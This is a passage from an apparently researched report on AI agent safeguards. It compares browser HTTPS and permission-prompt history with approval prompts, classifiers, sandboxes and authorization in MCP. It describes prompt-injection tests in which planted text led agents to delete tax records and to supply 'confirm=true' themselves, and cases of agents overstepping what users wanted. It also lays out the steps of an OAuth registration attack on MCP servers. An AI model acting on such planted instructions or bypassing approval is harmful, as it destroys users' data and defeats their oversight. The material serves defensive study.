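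The first labels applied to the pages where an attack could do the most damage, and did not affect most blogs and news sites. The EFF (2017) estimated that about half of web traffic was encrypted at the time, and that 66% of pages were encrypted by the end of that year. The labels also ended an odd situation in which only sites that had tried HTTPS could trigger a warning.

### Can the causes be separated?

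The evidence only partly shows which measures made HTTPS the default. The ranking signal, the federal order, free certificates, restricted features and the first labels all arrived within two and a half years, and nobody assigned them to sites at random. HTTPS was also growing before most of them, with the number of top-million sites that had certificates rising by 23% between 2012 and 2013.

Felt and colleagues credit growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms, and growth among top sites to public demand and the restricted features. This fits later figures on who used Let's Encrypt, but it is the researchers' judgement rather than a test result. The evidence of an effect is strongest for the federal order, because federal sites can be compared with private ones, and there is almost none for the ranking signal. The effect of the labels is hard to judge because sites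 knew about them in advance, so a site that moved in 2016 may have been reacting to a warning that did not appear until 2017.

Some of the measures probably also depended on each other. A small shop could hardly have responded to the "Not secure" label without an affordable certificate, and it might never have bothered to get a free one without the label.

### The last few per cent

In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would ask users for permission before opening any public site without HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, and had hardly changed since. An attacker needs only one unencrypted visit to send someone to a malicious page, so the remaining few per cent still posed a risk.

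The "Not secure" label could not make the remaining HTTP visits safe. Many of them were redirects, in which an old address immediately sends the browser to an HTTPS page. The user never sees the unencrypted step, but an attacker can intercept it. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, add that people often overlook the label and that it appears only after the connection has exposed their data.

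Chrome had offered a stricter setting, "Always Use Secure Connections", since 2022, but users had to find it and turn it on. With this setting, Chrome tries HTTPS first. If that fails, it shows a warning and loads the site over HTTP only if the user approves. According to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*, the browser remembers this approval for 15 days and renews it with each visit, so someone who regularly uses an HTTP-only site may see the warning only once.

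Google also exempted private sites, such as the settings page of a home router at 192.168.0.1. Thousands of routers share that address, so no certificate authority can confirm who owns it. Private sites were the largest source of unencrypted visits, and leaving them out raised the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. An attacker would have to be on the same local network to exploit such a visit, so the exemption removed many warnings and added fairly little risk.

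Before setting a date, Google turned the setting on for a small percentage of users in Chrome 141. The median user saw less than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits. Many of them could have switched to HTTPS with little difficulty but had not paid attention to the problem.

Google planned to enable the setting in two stages. Chrome 147 would enable it in April 2026 for more than a billion users who had opted into Enhanced Safe Browsing, a stronger protection mode, and Chrome 154 would enable it for everyone in October. By the end of March, Google had moved the first stage to Chrome 150 but kept the October date for everyone else, according to its *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026).

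Chrome 154 came out on 22 September 2026 with the warning on by default, as the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported in *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). This was slightly earlier than planned, probably because Chrome had just started releasing a new version every two weeks instead of every four. On 21 October Google confirmed that the change had reached all users.

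Nearly 95% of desktop users now see no such warning in a given week, and under 1% see three or more, according to Google's figures in Pogorelec (2026), *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*. Warnings are rarer than they were in the trial, as Google had expected with more sites moving to HTTPS. The figures don't measure how many people turn back when they see one.

Users can still continue to the site or turn the setting off, as Oberoi (2026) explains in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*. Employers can approve particular sites in advance or stop their staff from disabling the warning. Google says Chrome is the first browser to show the warning by default. Safari, Firefox and Edge also try HTTPS first but leave the warning optional.

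Certificates are still changing. Some changes come from rules that browser makers and certificate authorities vote on, and others from decisions by a single browser maker. For example, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives a March 2027 deadline for replacing certain keys.

### Why the order mattered

Broadly, cheap tools came first, then incentives, then warnings, and finally the default, although the ranking signal and the federal order both came before Let's Encrypt opened. The later steps would have been hard to take early. If Chrome had asked permission before loading every unencrypted site in 2011, people would have seen the prompt constantly and learned to click through it. To remove the prompt from their site, a small shop owner would probably have had to pay for a certificate and install it by hand.

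The warnings could also begin once most browsing had moved to HTTPS, even though most sites had not. When Chrome labelled its first pages, 90% of the million sites in Felt and colleagues' survey still did not use HTTPS by default. This was tolerable because people spent so much of their time on the other 10%. For an agent safeguard, the corresponding figure would be the share of agents' actions that it already covers, which a count of the companies that have adopted it could overstate or understate.

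HTTPS adoption plateaued after 2020, which is a reason to go beyond incentives. Five years of labels and free certificates had little effect on the remaining sites, even though some needed only to fix a redirect. Their owners had a reason to make the change once Chrome put a date in its release schedule.

Chrome could set that date because a browser can tell with certainty whether a connection uses HTTPS. It cannot recognise an agent's purchases as reliably, and delaying a default would not improve its ability to do so.

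## What did browser permissions show about asking users?

When software cannot judge whether an action is acceptable, it can ask the user. Browsers ask users before letting a website access their location, camera or microphone, or send them notifications. Websites asked for permission to send notifications so often that browser makers began to hide many of the prompts. Coding agents now have a similar problem, except that their users approve nearly everything.

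### How a permission works

Suppose the T-shirt shop wants to show a customer the nearest branch:

1. A script on the shop's page requests the customer's location.
2. The browser looks for a stored answer for this site and this feature.
3. If it finds none, it shows a prompt that names the site.
4. It stores the customer's answer and gives the page either the location or an error.

W3C's *Permissions* (2025) defines three permission states: "granted", "denied" and "prompt", which means the user hasn't decided yet. By default, the browser stores the answer for each permission under the site's origin, which is roughly its address. If a user lets a shop's site use their location, that permission therefore doesn't cover the camera or any other shop's site.

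The Permissions API lets a page read a permission's current state without prompting the user. For example, a shop's page can show a "Find my nearest branch" button if the state of the location permission is "prompt", or a plain list of branches if it is "denied".

A related mechanism, Permissions Policy, lets a site limit what the pages it embeds can do. Browsers turn geolocation off by default in frames from other sites, so if the shop embeds a map from maps.example, it has to pass the feature on:

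```
<iframe src="https://maps.example/branches"
        allow="geolocation"></iframe>
```

The shop can also send the header `Permissions-Policy: geolocation=()`, which disables geolocation on its page and in every frame inside it. According to MDN's *Permissions Policy*, the browser then doesn't ask the user, and the Permissions API returns "denied".

Browsers generally ask for permission in the name of the main site, so when a shop passes a feature on to a map, a customer who has already allowed the shop may see no further prompt. W3C's *Permissions Policy* (2026) points this out in a similar example. The customer is trusting the shop's choice of supplier, perhaps without knowing that another company supplies the map.

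### One feature at a time

W3C's geolocation group was preparing its first public draft in November 2008 and had published it by mid-January 2009, according to Cafe con Leche's *XML News from Tuesday, January 13, 2009*. W3C made the specification a Recommendation in 2013.

In *Privacy Issues of the W3C Geolocation API*, Doty, Mulligan and Wilde (2010) examined a late draft of the API specification. The draft required browsers to get the user's express permission, identify the site that was asking and let users withdraw permission later. It did not say whether a stored permission should ever expire, and browsers differed on this. They also found a problem that no change to the prompt would fix. If a site started using people's locations for a new purpose, the old permission would still apply, and even an honest site had no way to tell the browser to ask again.

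Other features had their own permission rules. A page could check whether it had permission to send notifications, but for geolocation it had to request access to find out, according to CodeProject's *Using the Permissions API*, a copy of Mozilla's documentation. The Permissions API let pages check both in the same way.

A common way of requesting permission proved harder. W3C's Web Incubator Community Group drafted one in *Requesting Permissions*, but an older copy of Mozilla's documentation, hosted on CodeProject, lists no browser that supported it. One difficulty, according to the draft, is that in a browser that doesn't store answers, the method would prompt the user and then still report that the user had not decided.

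The *Permissions* specification was still a Working Draft in October 2025, 17 years after the geolocation work began. It defines the three permission states, the steps for reading them, and a rule that pages outside a secure context always get "denied". Browsers don't have to explain that rule in a prompt, because it requires no judgement from the user.

The specification leaves the wording, appearance and timing of prompts to each browser and is, in its own words, "intentionally vague" about them. Browsers can also decide how long a permission lasts if the feature's own specification doesn't suggest a period. They may refuse a request on the user's behalf, based on what that user and others have done before. As a result, prompts are inconsistent between browsers, but Mozilla and Google could redesign theirs without first getting W3C to agree on a new text.

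### Do people read them?

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), an early study of whether phone users pay attention to permission requests, surveyed 308 users online and watched others install an app in person. At the time, Android listed everything an app wanted access to just before installation, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. In each part of the study, about 17% looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, ten did not know the list existed.

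Users could read the list of permissions and still misunderstand it. Only eight of 302 survey respondents answered all three questions about permissions correctly. Android put the permission to place phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Of the respondents asked about that permission, 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card, and only slightly more (35%) chose the right answer.

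Three people in the face-to-face study said they used to look at permissions but had stopped. About 90% of apps showed the list, so it did little to distinguish risky apps from safe ones. The lists were still of some use, because a fifth of the participants could describe a particular app they had rejected over its permissions. Six of the 25 had learned about permissions from reviews, so a few careful readers can help others considering the same app.

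Browser prompts appear one at a time and closer to the moment of use, which should make them easier to understand. But by 2019 many sites were requesting notification permission as soon as a page opened. Mozilla's *Reducing Notification Permission Prompt Spam in Firefox* (2019) announced experiments with limiting these requests. Later that year, Mozilla reported that Firefox 63 users had seen 1.45 billion notification prompts in a single month and accepted 23.66 million, or 1.6%. They clicked "Not Now" on about 500 million.

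Users accepted a first request much more often when it followed a click, tap or key press. In those cases, existing Firefox users accepted 24% of requests and new users 56%. This doesn't prove that the click changed anyone's mind, because a person who presses a "Notify me" button has usually decided already. The result was still enough for Mozilla, which wanted to remove prompts that nobody wanted. Firefox 72 began showing the full prompt only after an interaction, and otherwise displayed a small icon in the address bar. The interaction has to come within the previous five seconds, according to Harbach (2024).

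### Chrome's quieter prompt

Notification prompts were unpopular in Chrome too. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues analysed more than 800 million notification prompts that Chrome showed over ten days in March 2020 (*"Shhh...be quiet!"*, 2021). Users granted 10% of them on desktop and 21% on Android.

How people refused depended on the device. The average desktop user denied 15% of prompts and ignored or dismissed most of the rest, while the average Android user denied 54%. The Android prompt blocked the page until the user chose an answer, but the desktop prompt did not. The researchers could not separate the effect of this from other differences between phones and computers, but they believed it mattered a lot. If so, people's answers partly reflect what they have to do to make the prompt go away.

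Google designed a quieter prompt, which on a desktop is a crossed-out bell in the address bar that users can click if they want notifications. In an early test, it reduced grants too much, by between 79% and 98% depending on the design, so some users who would have said yes were no longer granting permission.

Chrome therefore uses the quiet prompt selectively, for people who repeatedly block notifications and on sites where most visitors block them. To be listed as such a site, it must have shown at least 1,000 prompts in 28 days and have one of the highest denial rates. Chrome still shows the ordinary prompt to 30% of the visitors who would otherwise get the quiet one, so that a site that improves can get off the list. In a trial with more than 40 million users, this selective approach cut unnecessary actions on prompts by up to 30% and reduced grants by less than 5%.

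Microsoft adopted the quiet prompt for Edge and turned it on for every site. Chrome has since begun removing notification permission from sites that a user no longer interacts with, according to Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*. Browser makers have settled, in different ways, some of what the specifications left open, such as when a permission ends.

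### Tying the request to a click

Google also tried to build the click into the page. Its `<permission>` element was a button that the browser drew and controlled, but sites could place it next to the relevant feature. Google tested it in an origin trial, a limited public test of an unfinished browser feature on chosen websites. The video-call company Zoom reported 46.9% fewer camera and microphone errors, partly because the button helped people undo an earlier refusal.

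Apple and Mozilla objected that a single element for every feature would be too complex, because the features behave so differently. Google dropped the general version and released a `<geolocation>` element in Chrome 144, as *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) explains. A site can style the button to match its design but cannot make it transparent or its text unreadable, since either could trick people into clicking. Clicking the button opens the browser's prompt if the user has not decided yet.

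The trial ran from Chrome 126 to Chrome 143 and was extended four times. When Google's developers proposed the release in Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2025), Mozilla supported the element, and WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, had not given an opinion. No other browser was known to be adopting it. Browser makers had again found it easier to advance one feature than a common model.

### When browsers refuse to ask

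Before deciding how to ask users for permission, a browser maker has to decide whether to offer the feature at all. In June 2020 Apple said it had declined to add 16 features to Safari, including access to Bluetooth devices and MIDI musical instruments, according to Slashdot's *Apple Declined To Implement 16 Web APIs in Safari*. Apple was concerned about fingerprinting, in which a site recognises a device by its combination of technical details.

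One critic quoted in *Is WebKit Sabotaging the Future of the Open Web?* (2020) asked why Safari couldn't just ask users for permission, as it does for location. Marcos Cáceres replied that Mozilla would not implement the features either, for the same reason as WebKit. A reader's comment on CSS-Tricks summarises Mozilla's argument that no prompt can explain to a non-technical person how dangerous access to USB or Bluetooth devices can be. Researchers had already used Chrome's USB feature to attack YubiKeys, small devices for logging in securely.

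Fingerprinting is even harder to explain in a permission prompt. Someone who lets a music site use a keyboard is thinking about music, and has no practical way to tell how much the list of connected instruments adds to the information the site already has about the device.

When a browser refuses to support a feature, people who understand the risk can't choose to accept it, and developers can't rely on the feature in every browser. WebKit has nevertheless held its position. It closed the request in Hamilton (2022), *(Anti Tracking) Unsupported API's Compromise Request*, as invalid. In May 2026 Caceres (2026), by then at Apple, wrote that WebKit still opposed an `<install>` element for adding web apps to a device. Installed apps gain extra capabilities, and WebKit's developers want the browser's own interface to control installation.

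### Coding agents get a yes

Unlike browser users, users of coding agents accept most permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of them, and the company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. One likely reason is that a visitor can ignore a site's request for notifications and carry on reading, while a developer who has given an agent a job usually has to approve the command before the job can continue.

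Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage, but the decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

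The prompts also give people little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in that file. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line.

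People seem to review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of the rejected plans must have been turned down for quality rather than safety, but the rejections show that people read what they are approving when they are asked less often and the request describes the work as a whole.

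Many users have stopped answering individual prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let nearly any program run.

Learning from these habits is riskier for an agent than for a browser. Chrome shows the quiet prompt to people who keep blocking notifications, and if it guesses wrong, they miss some notifications. A wrong guess by an agent could delete a database. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that products should not treat them as a wish to approve the same thing in future.

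Users can approve fewer actions without supervising less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as it happens instead of checking each command beforehand.

### Fewer prompts

Running an agent's commands in a sandbox can reduce the number of prompts, because the user gets one only when a command tries to reach files or network addresses outside the sandbox. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The drawback is that each new tool or website the agent needs may require setting up another exception.

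In auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, a separate model called a classifier decides whether risky actions can run, instead of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read, so that these can't influence it to approve an action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

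In Anthropic's first evaluation, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but in a small sample of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, it missed about nine (17%). In the later comparison with the paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It is much better than a tired person clicking through prompts but possibly worse than a careful one, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

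The classifier also has limits similar to WebKit's refusals. Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside service. A user who still wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### A task that crosses many sites

A coding agent usually works in one project, which gives a sandbox an obvious boundary. But if a user asks a browsing agent to buy a T-shirt for a friend, the agent might find the friend's size in an email, look up the address in an online address book, compare three shops and place an order. This task involves five sites, and a browser would keep separate permissions for each.

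Asking users at every site would soon produce the habits described above and still not address the main danger. The agent has to read the email and type into the shop's order form to do its task, but it could also copy a private message into that form, perhaps because of instructions planted in a product review. Permissions for location or a camera don't cover this, because any site can receive text that a visitor types into it.

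The `<geolocation>` element wouldn't help either, because a click is good evidence of what a person wants only if that person made it. If an agent clicks, the browser would need a separate confirmation from the user, such as the ones Chrome already has for some agent actions.

Stored answers can also permit more than the user intended. If the browser remembers that the user let the agent order from a shop, that permission could cover a much larger order next month. Doty and colleagues described the same weakness in geolocation in 2010. Similarly, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, but had not authorised it to overwrite the project's history.

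*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that Michael and Roesner found a similar problem in a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents. A permission set in advance may not suit the situation in which the agent later uses it. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can also stay within every permission and still do more than the task required. The agent may also look for another route after a refusal. If the user blocks an order at one shop, the agent could reasonably conclude that it should try the next.

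A permission that fitted the task would have to let the agent buy one T-shirt for at most $25 from any of the three shops, and give the friend's address only to the shop that gets the order. The permission would then have to expire. The user could check these conditions once, much like a plan. But few people would think of every condition beforehand, and a $6 delivery charge might be enough to make the agent stop and ask again.

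## Which safeguards began in frameworks, and which has MCP taken up?

A limit such as "one T-shirt, at most $25" must be enforced outside the model, and so far the agent framework or the application built on it has mostly done this. Since 2025, MCP has taken over part of this work and now has detailed rules for how an application gets access to a user's account on an outside service. But whether the user is asked before a tool runs still depends on the application, and most open-source applications don't ask by default.

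### What frameworks offer

Like Claude Code, many frameworks and coding agents offer approval prompts, allow and deny lists, and sandboxes. They may also offer three other kinds of safeguard:

- Input and output checks look for planted instructions in what the model reads, or for private data in what it sends.
- Step and spending limits end a run after a set number of actions or a set cost.
- Logs record what the agent did. They don't stop anything, but they help people work out what went wrong.

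*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. It confirmed 205 cases of a product having one of the mechanisms, and in 109 of these the user had to turn it on. However, one of the ten, automatic approval, removes a safeguard. The other nine account for 175 cases, and users had to turn on the safeguard in 83 of them, or a little under half.

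Logging was on by default in 20 of the 22 products known to have it. Read-only modes were off by default in 30 of the 31 products known to have them, as expected in products meant for writing code. Only four products were known to filter out prompt injections. More than half of the cases for closed-source products remained unresolved. The ten mechanisms the researchers studied don't include step or spending limits.

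Zhu and colleagues also tested nine of the mechanisms on six agents, with malicious instructions planted in project files and other material. With automatic approval on, the attacks achieved 95.6% of their aims, compared with 29.2% when a second model reviewed the agent's requests. Cutting off network access reduced attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but the share of task requirements the agents met also fell by 24.5 percentage points, because some of the work needed the network. Lists of forbidden commands reduced attack success by 40.4 percentage points and slightly improved the agents' work, because some attacks would have spoiled it. The researchers tested each mechanism on its own set of two to four tasks, so these figures cannot be used to rank the mechanisms.

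Applications that use MCP are also more likely to have logs, or controls for enabling or disabling particular tools or servers, than approval steps. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications. Of these, 90.8% had logs, 77.2% had the tool or server controls, and only 37.2% had an approval step. One in five had neither the controls nor an approval step.

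Commercial agents are harder to assess. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Ozisik and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents using public information and emails with their developers. Only four had an agent-specific system card, which is a developer's report on a system's safety, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

### What is on by default

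Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what 41 popular open-source products do with an ordinary MCP tool call under default settings. Seven ask the user first, and 32 run the call without an approval step. Codex CLI decides based on the server's hints about the tool, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a classifier. AI coding agents did the tracing, but a second agent checked 20 of the products and reached the same result for each.

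| Product | An MCP tool call under default settings | What people can add or change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Runs without asking (local servers) | An approval option |
| LangChain's MCP adapters | Run without asking | A check before each call, or separate approval software |
| Codex CLI | Asks, unless hints mark the tool as safe | A list of permitted tools, limits on files and network access |
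| VS Code | Asks, unless the tool is marked read-only or its server is in a sandbox | "Always allow" choices |
| Claude Code | For most subscribers, a classifier decides on risky actions | "Ask" and "deny" rules, a sandbox |

All 16 frameworks in the study run tool calls without approval by default. Their makers leave approval to the developer who builds the final product, and 12 of the 16 provide some way to add it. If the developer overlooks this, the agent will run every call without approval.

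*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) had described applications that asked users to confirm every tool call by default. The difference may only reflect which products each study covered. Qwen Code's developers, however, clearly did remove a prompt. They started from the code of Google's Gemini CLI, which asks the user for confirmation, and replaced the prompt with a classifier.

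### How MCP added authorization

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and its first specification did not require remote servers to check who was calling. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, attribute this to MCP's origins as a way to connect programs on one computer. A server on the internet that can read someone's email must identify which account to open and check whether the caller may use it.

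MCP's March 2025 version adopted OAuth, the system behind many "connect your account" buttons. The user logs in with the service and approves the application, which receives a temporary code and exchanges it for an access token. The application attaches this token to later requests and never receives the user's password. MCP also required applications to use PKCE. With PKCE, the application creates a one-time secret at the start and has to present it when it exchanges the code, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.

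In June 2025, MCP tied each token to one server. Under the June rules, the application has to name the intended server when it requests a token. If the user's agent gives the T-shirt shop's server a token meant for the shop, and the shop tries it on the user's email server, the email server has to reject it.

MCP also changed how applications identify themselves. An agent may connect to a server whose owner has never heard of it, so the March version recommended dynamic client registration, in which an application registers itself automatically. But an attacker can register the same way. The November 2025 version preferred to identify an application by a file that describes it, which the application's maker publishes at a fixed web address.

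The fifth version of MCP came out in July 2026. By then, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several new authorization rules, including one that bars an application from reusing its credentials with a different login service. The new version also deprecated dynamic client registration, with at least twelve months' notice before removal.

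The July version also deprecated Roots, which let an application tell a server which folders to work in. IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026) points out that Roots was only advisory and never confined a server to those folders. A sandbox is a better way to enforce that limit.

Authorization as a whole has remained optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) recommends that remote servers that use authorization follow its rules, and that local servers not follow them. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, confirms that authorization is still optional in the July 2026 version.

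### One order, step by step

Suppose the T-shirt shop runs an MCP server with a tool called `place_order`. Under the July 2026 version, the agent's order would look roughly like this:

```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer k39fQ...
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: place_order

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_order",
    "arguments": { "item": "T-shirt, M", "quantity": 1 },
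    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

The `Authorization` line carries the access token. The word `elicitation` means that the application can pass a question from the shop to the user. The whole exchange has seven steps:

| Step | Required | Recommended or optional |
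|---|---|---|
| 1. The application fetches the shop's list of tools | The server includes caching instructions | The server may add hints, and the application should show the user which tools the model can use |
| 2. The user logs in | If the shop uses authorization, its login service follows OAuth 2.1 and the application requests a token for this server only | Using authorization at all |
| 3. The model chooses `place_order` | No approval | The application should ask for confirmation, and a person should be able to refuse |
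| 4. The application sends the call | The request states the protocol version and the application's capabilities | The application should identify itself |
| 5. The server checks the token | With authorization, the server rejects tokens meant for others | |
| 6. The shop asks the user a question | If saved information about the order affects authorization, the server protects it from tampering | Asking at all, and tying that information to one user with an expiry time |
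| 7. The server returns the result | The server marks the result as complete | |

At step 6, the shop might ask whether the user accepts a $6 delivery charge. Until July 2026, servers commonly kept the connection open while the user decided. Now the server replies that it needs more input and ends the exchange. The application then repeats the call with the user's answer.

The Model Context Protocol specification only recommends the approval at step 3, and nothing in the request shows the shop whether anyone gave it.

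### How many servers check who is calling?

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any login, which MCP allows because authorization is optional. Another 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% relied on a fixed token or key. Most of the open servers that the researchers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 internal records from a company's customer database, including names and phone numbers.

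*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth. This figure includes servers with fixed tokens, so the comparable share in Zhou and colleagues' larger sample is about 70%. *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run commands on the server's computer without logging in.

Servers that use OAuth often use it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each. On 114 servers, anyone could register an application with any return address, which allows the following attack:

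1. The attacker registers an application whose return address is the attacker's own website.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the service's real login page.
3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The service sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then use the victim's account.

PKCE does not protect against this attack, because the attacker starts the login and therefore knows the secret. Also, 81 of the servers let applications omit PKCE or use a weak form of it. Developers may not notice that PKCE is missing because logins still work without it, much as a page still works when the site's CSP has no rule for plug-ins.

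The researchers tested only servers with dynamic registration, where the most common flaw occurs, and had to leave out 316 candidates with strict company access controls. The 119 servers are therefore not typical of all servers with OAuth. These mistakes are common among servers that outsiders can easily join, but the results probably overstate how common they are among other servers.

Hosting companies may help here, as they did with HTTPS. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) reached 76 servers, 56 of them on the hosting platform Smithery. Smithery puts a login in front of its customers' servers, and 53 of the 56 required one. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, ten required a login and seven were open. The sample is small, and developers who choose Smithery may differ from others. The logins also blocked Sohail's security scanner,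 which could check only the seven open servers for malicious tool descriptions.

### Why an application can't rely on a server's hints

A login shows the server who is calling, but it doesn't show the application whether the server's hints about its tools are true. Besides the read-only hint, MCP has one for destructive tools, whose actions can't be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says applications should ask the user before running destructive tools but may run read-only tools automatically.

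The server writes these hints. If a dishonest shop marks `place_order` as read-only, an application that relies on the hint will place orders without asking the user. MCP therefore requires applications to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but each application must decide which servers to trust.

An application can safely let an unknown server's hints add prompts, but not remove them, because a false "destructive" hint causes an unnecessary prompt, while a false "read-only" hint could cost the user money. In practice, letting hints add prompts makes little difference, because MCP already treats a tool without hints as destructive.

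Honest developers can also get a tool's description wrong or forget to update it when they change the code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that applications not trust tool descriptions by default and that they check tools before offering them to a model.

Many servers don't use the hints. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools and found that 74% had at least one hint. But one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on them. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no hints. Applications also mostly ignore the hints. In 39 of the 41 products that Yao and colleagues examined, marking a tool as destructive made no difference.

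### Each side expects the other to ask

A server can ask the user for confirmation itself, as in step 6, but Yao and colleagues estimate from a sample of 1,000 code repositories that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation of their own. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned its confirmation off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the open-source applications in the study don't gate these calls.

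Even a server that requests confirmation may act without a person's approval. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that request confirmation by default before doing something destructive. If the application can't pass the request on to a person, 30 of these tools go ahead anyway. Another 100 accept a confirmation such as `confirm=true`, which the model can supply.

The researchers tested this by asking agents to delete one note from a list that also contained a planted instruction to delete tax records. Four of the five inexpensive models they tried deleted the records in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. When the server required `confirm=true` and the planted text didn't mention it, the models still supplied it in 127 of their 169 attempts to delete the records.

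Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without any enforced approval. The figure falls to 47.5% when seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, are added, which is about what one would expect if those seven hardly ever ran a destructive tool unapproved. However, the researchers relied only on the companies' documentation for those seven.

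They also calculated the effects of stricter rules. If every application asked the user to approve any tool not marked as safe, only 5.4% of the pairs would lack approval. But users would face a prompt for 82.6% of the pairs in which a suspicious-looking tool was harmless, up from 32.5%, which would add to approval fatigue. If every destructive tool refused to run until its server had an answer from the user, 71% of the pairs would end in a refusal, because most applications can't pass the server's question to the user. Some of those refusals would come after the user had already approved the call in the application, because the server can't detect that approval.

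Yao and colleagues suggest letting an application declare that it obtains human approval, so that the server asks for approval only when the application hasn't. This could prevent duplicate requests when the declaration is true, but the server would have to trust it. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) notes that even the name an application gives in its requests is not an authenticated identity.

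### Why judgement stays with the application

Access tokens needed a shared standard because the application, the login service and the server all have to handle them the same way. Server operators also have their own reason to check tokens, which is to protect their users' accounts, and a token either passes the check or fails. Sandboxes, spending limits and approval prompts can work inside one product, so a developer can add them without waiting for anyone else to agree.

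The shop also lacks the information to judge whether an action fits the task. Its server receives an item, a quantity and a token, but not the user's original request. The token shows that the user let this application use the shop, but it looks the same whether the user wanted the T-shirt or a planted review led the agent to order it. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a server accepting a token and the user's own system authorising the agent to act. Sending the shop the whole conversation would expose private information, and the shop would still have an interest in making the sale.

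The application has access to the conversation, but there may not be a user present to approve an action. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI without a user present, it refused every deletion because nobody could approve it. That is a sensible default for a personal computer, but a company that runs an agent overnight to clear out old files would need the deletions to go ahead. Requiring a person's approval each time would rule out such uses, which may be one reason MCP still only recommends asking for it. The recommendation had the same wording in July 2026 as in November 2025, while the authorization rules had changed in every version since the first.

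## Can model providers own the safeguards?

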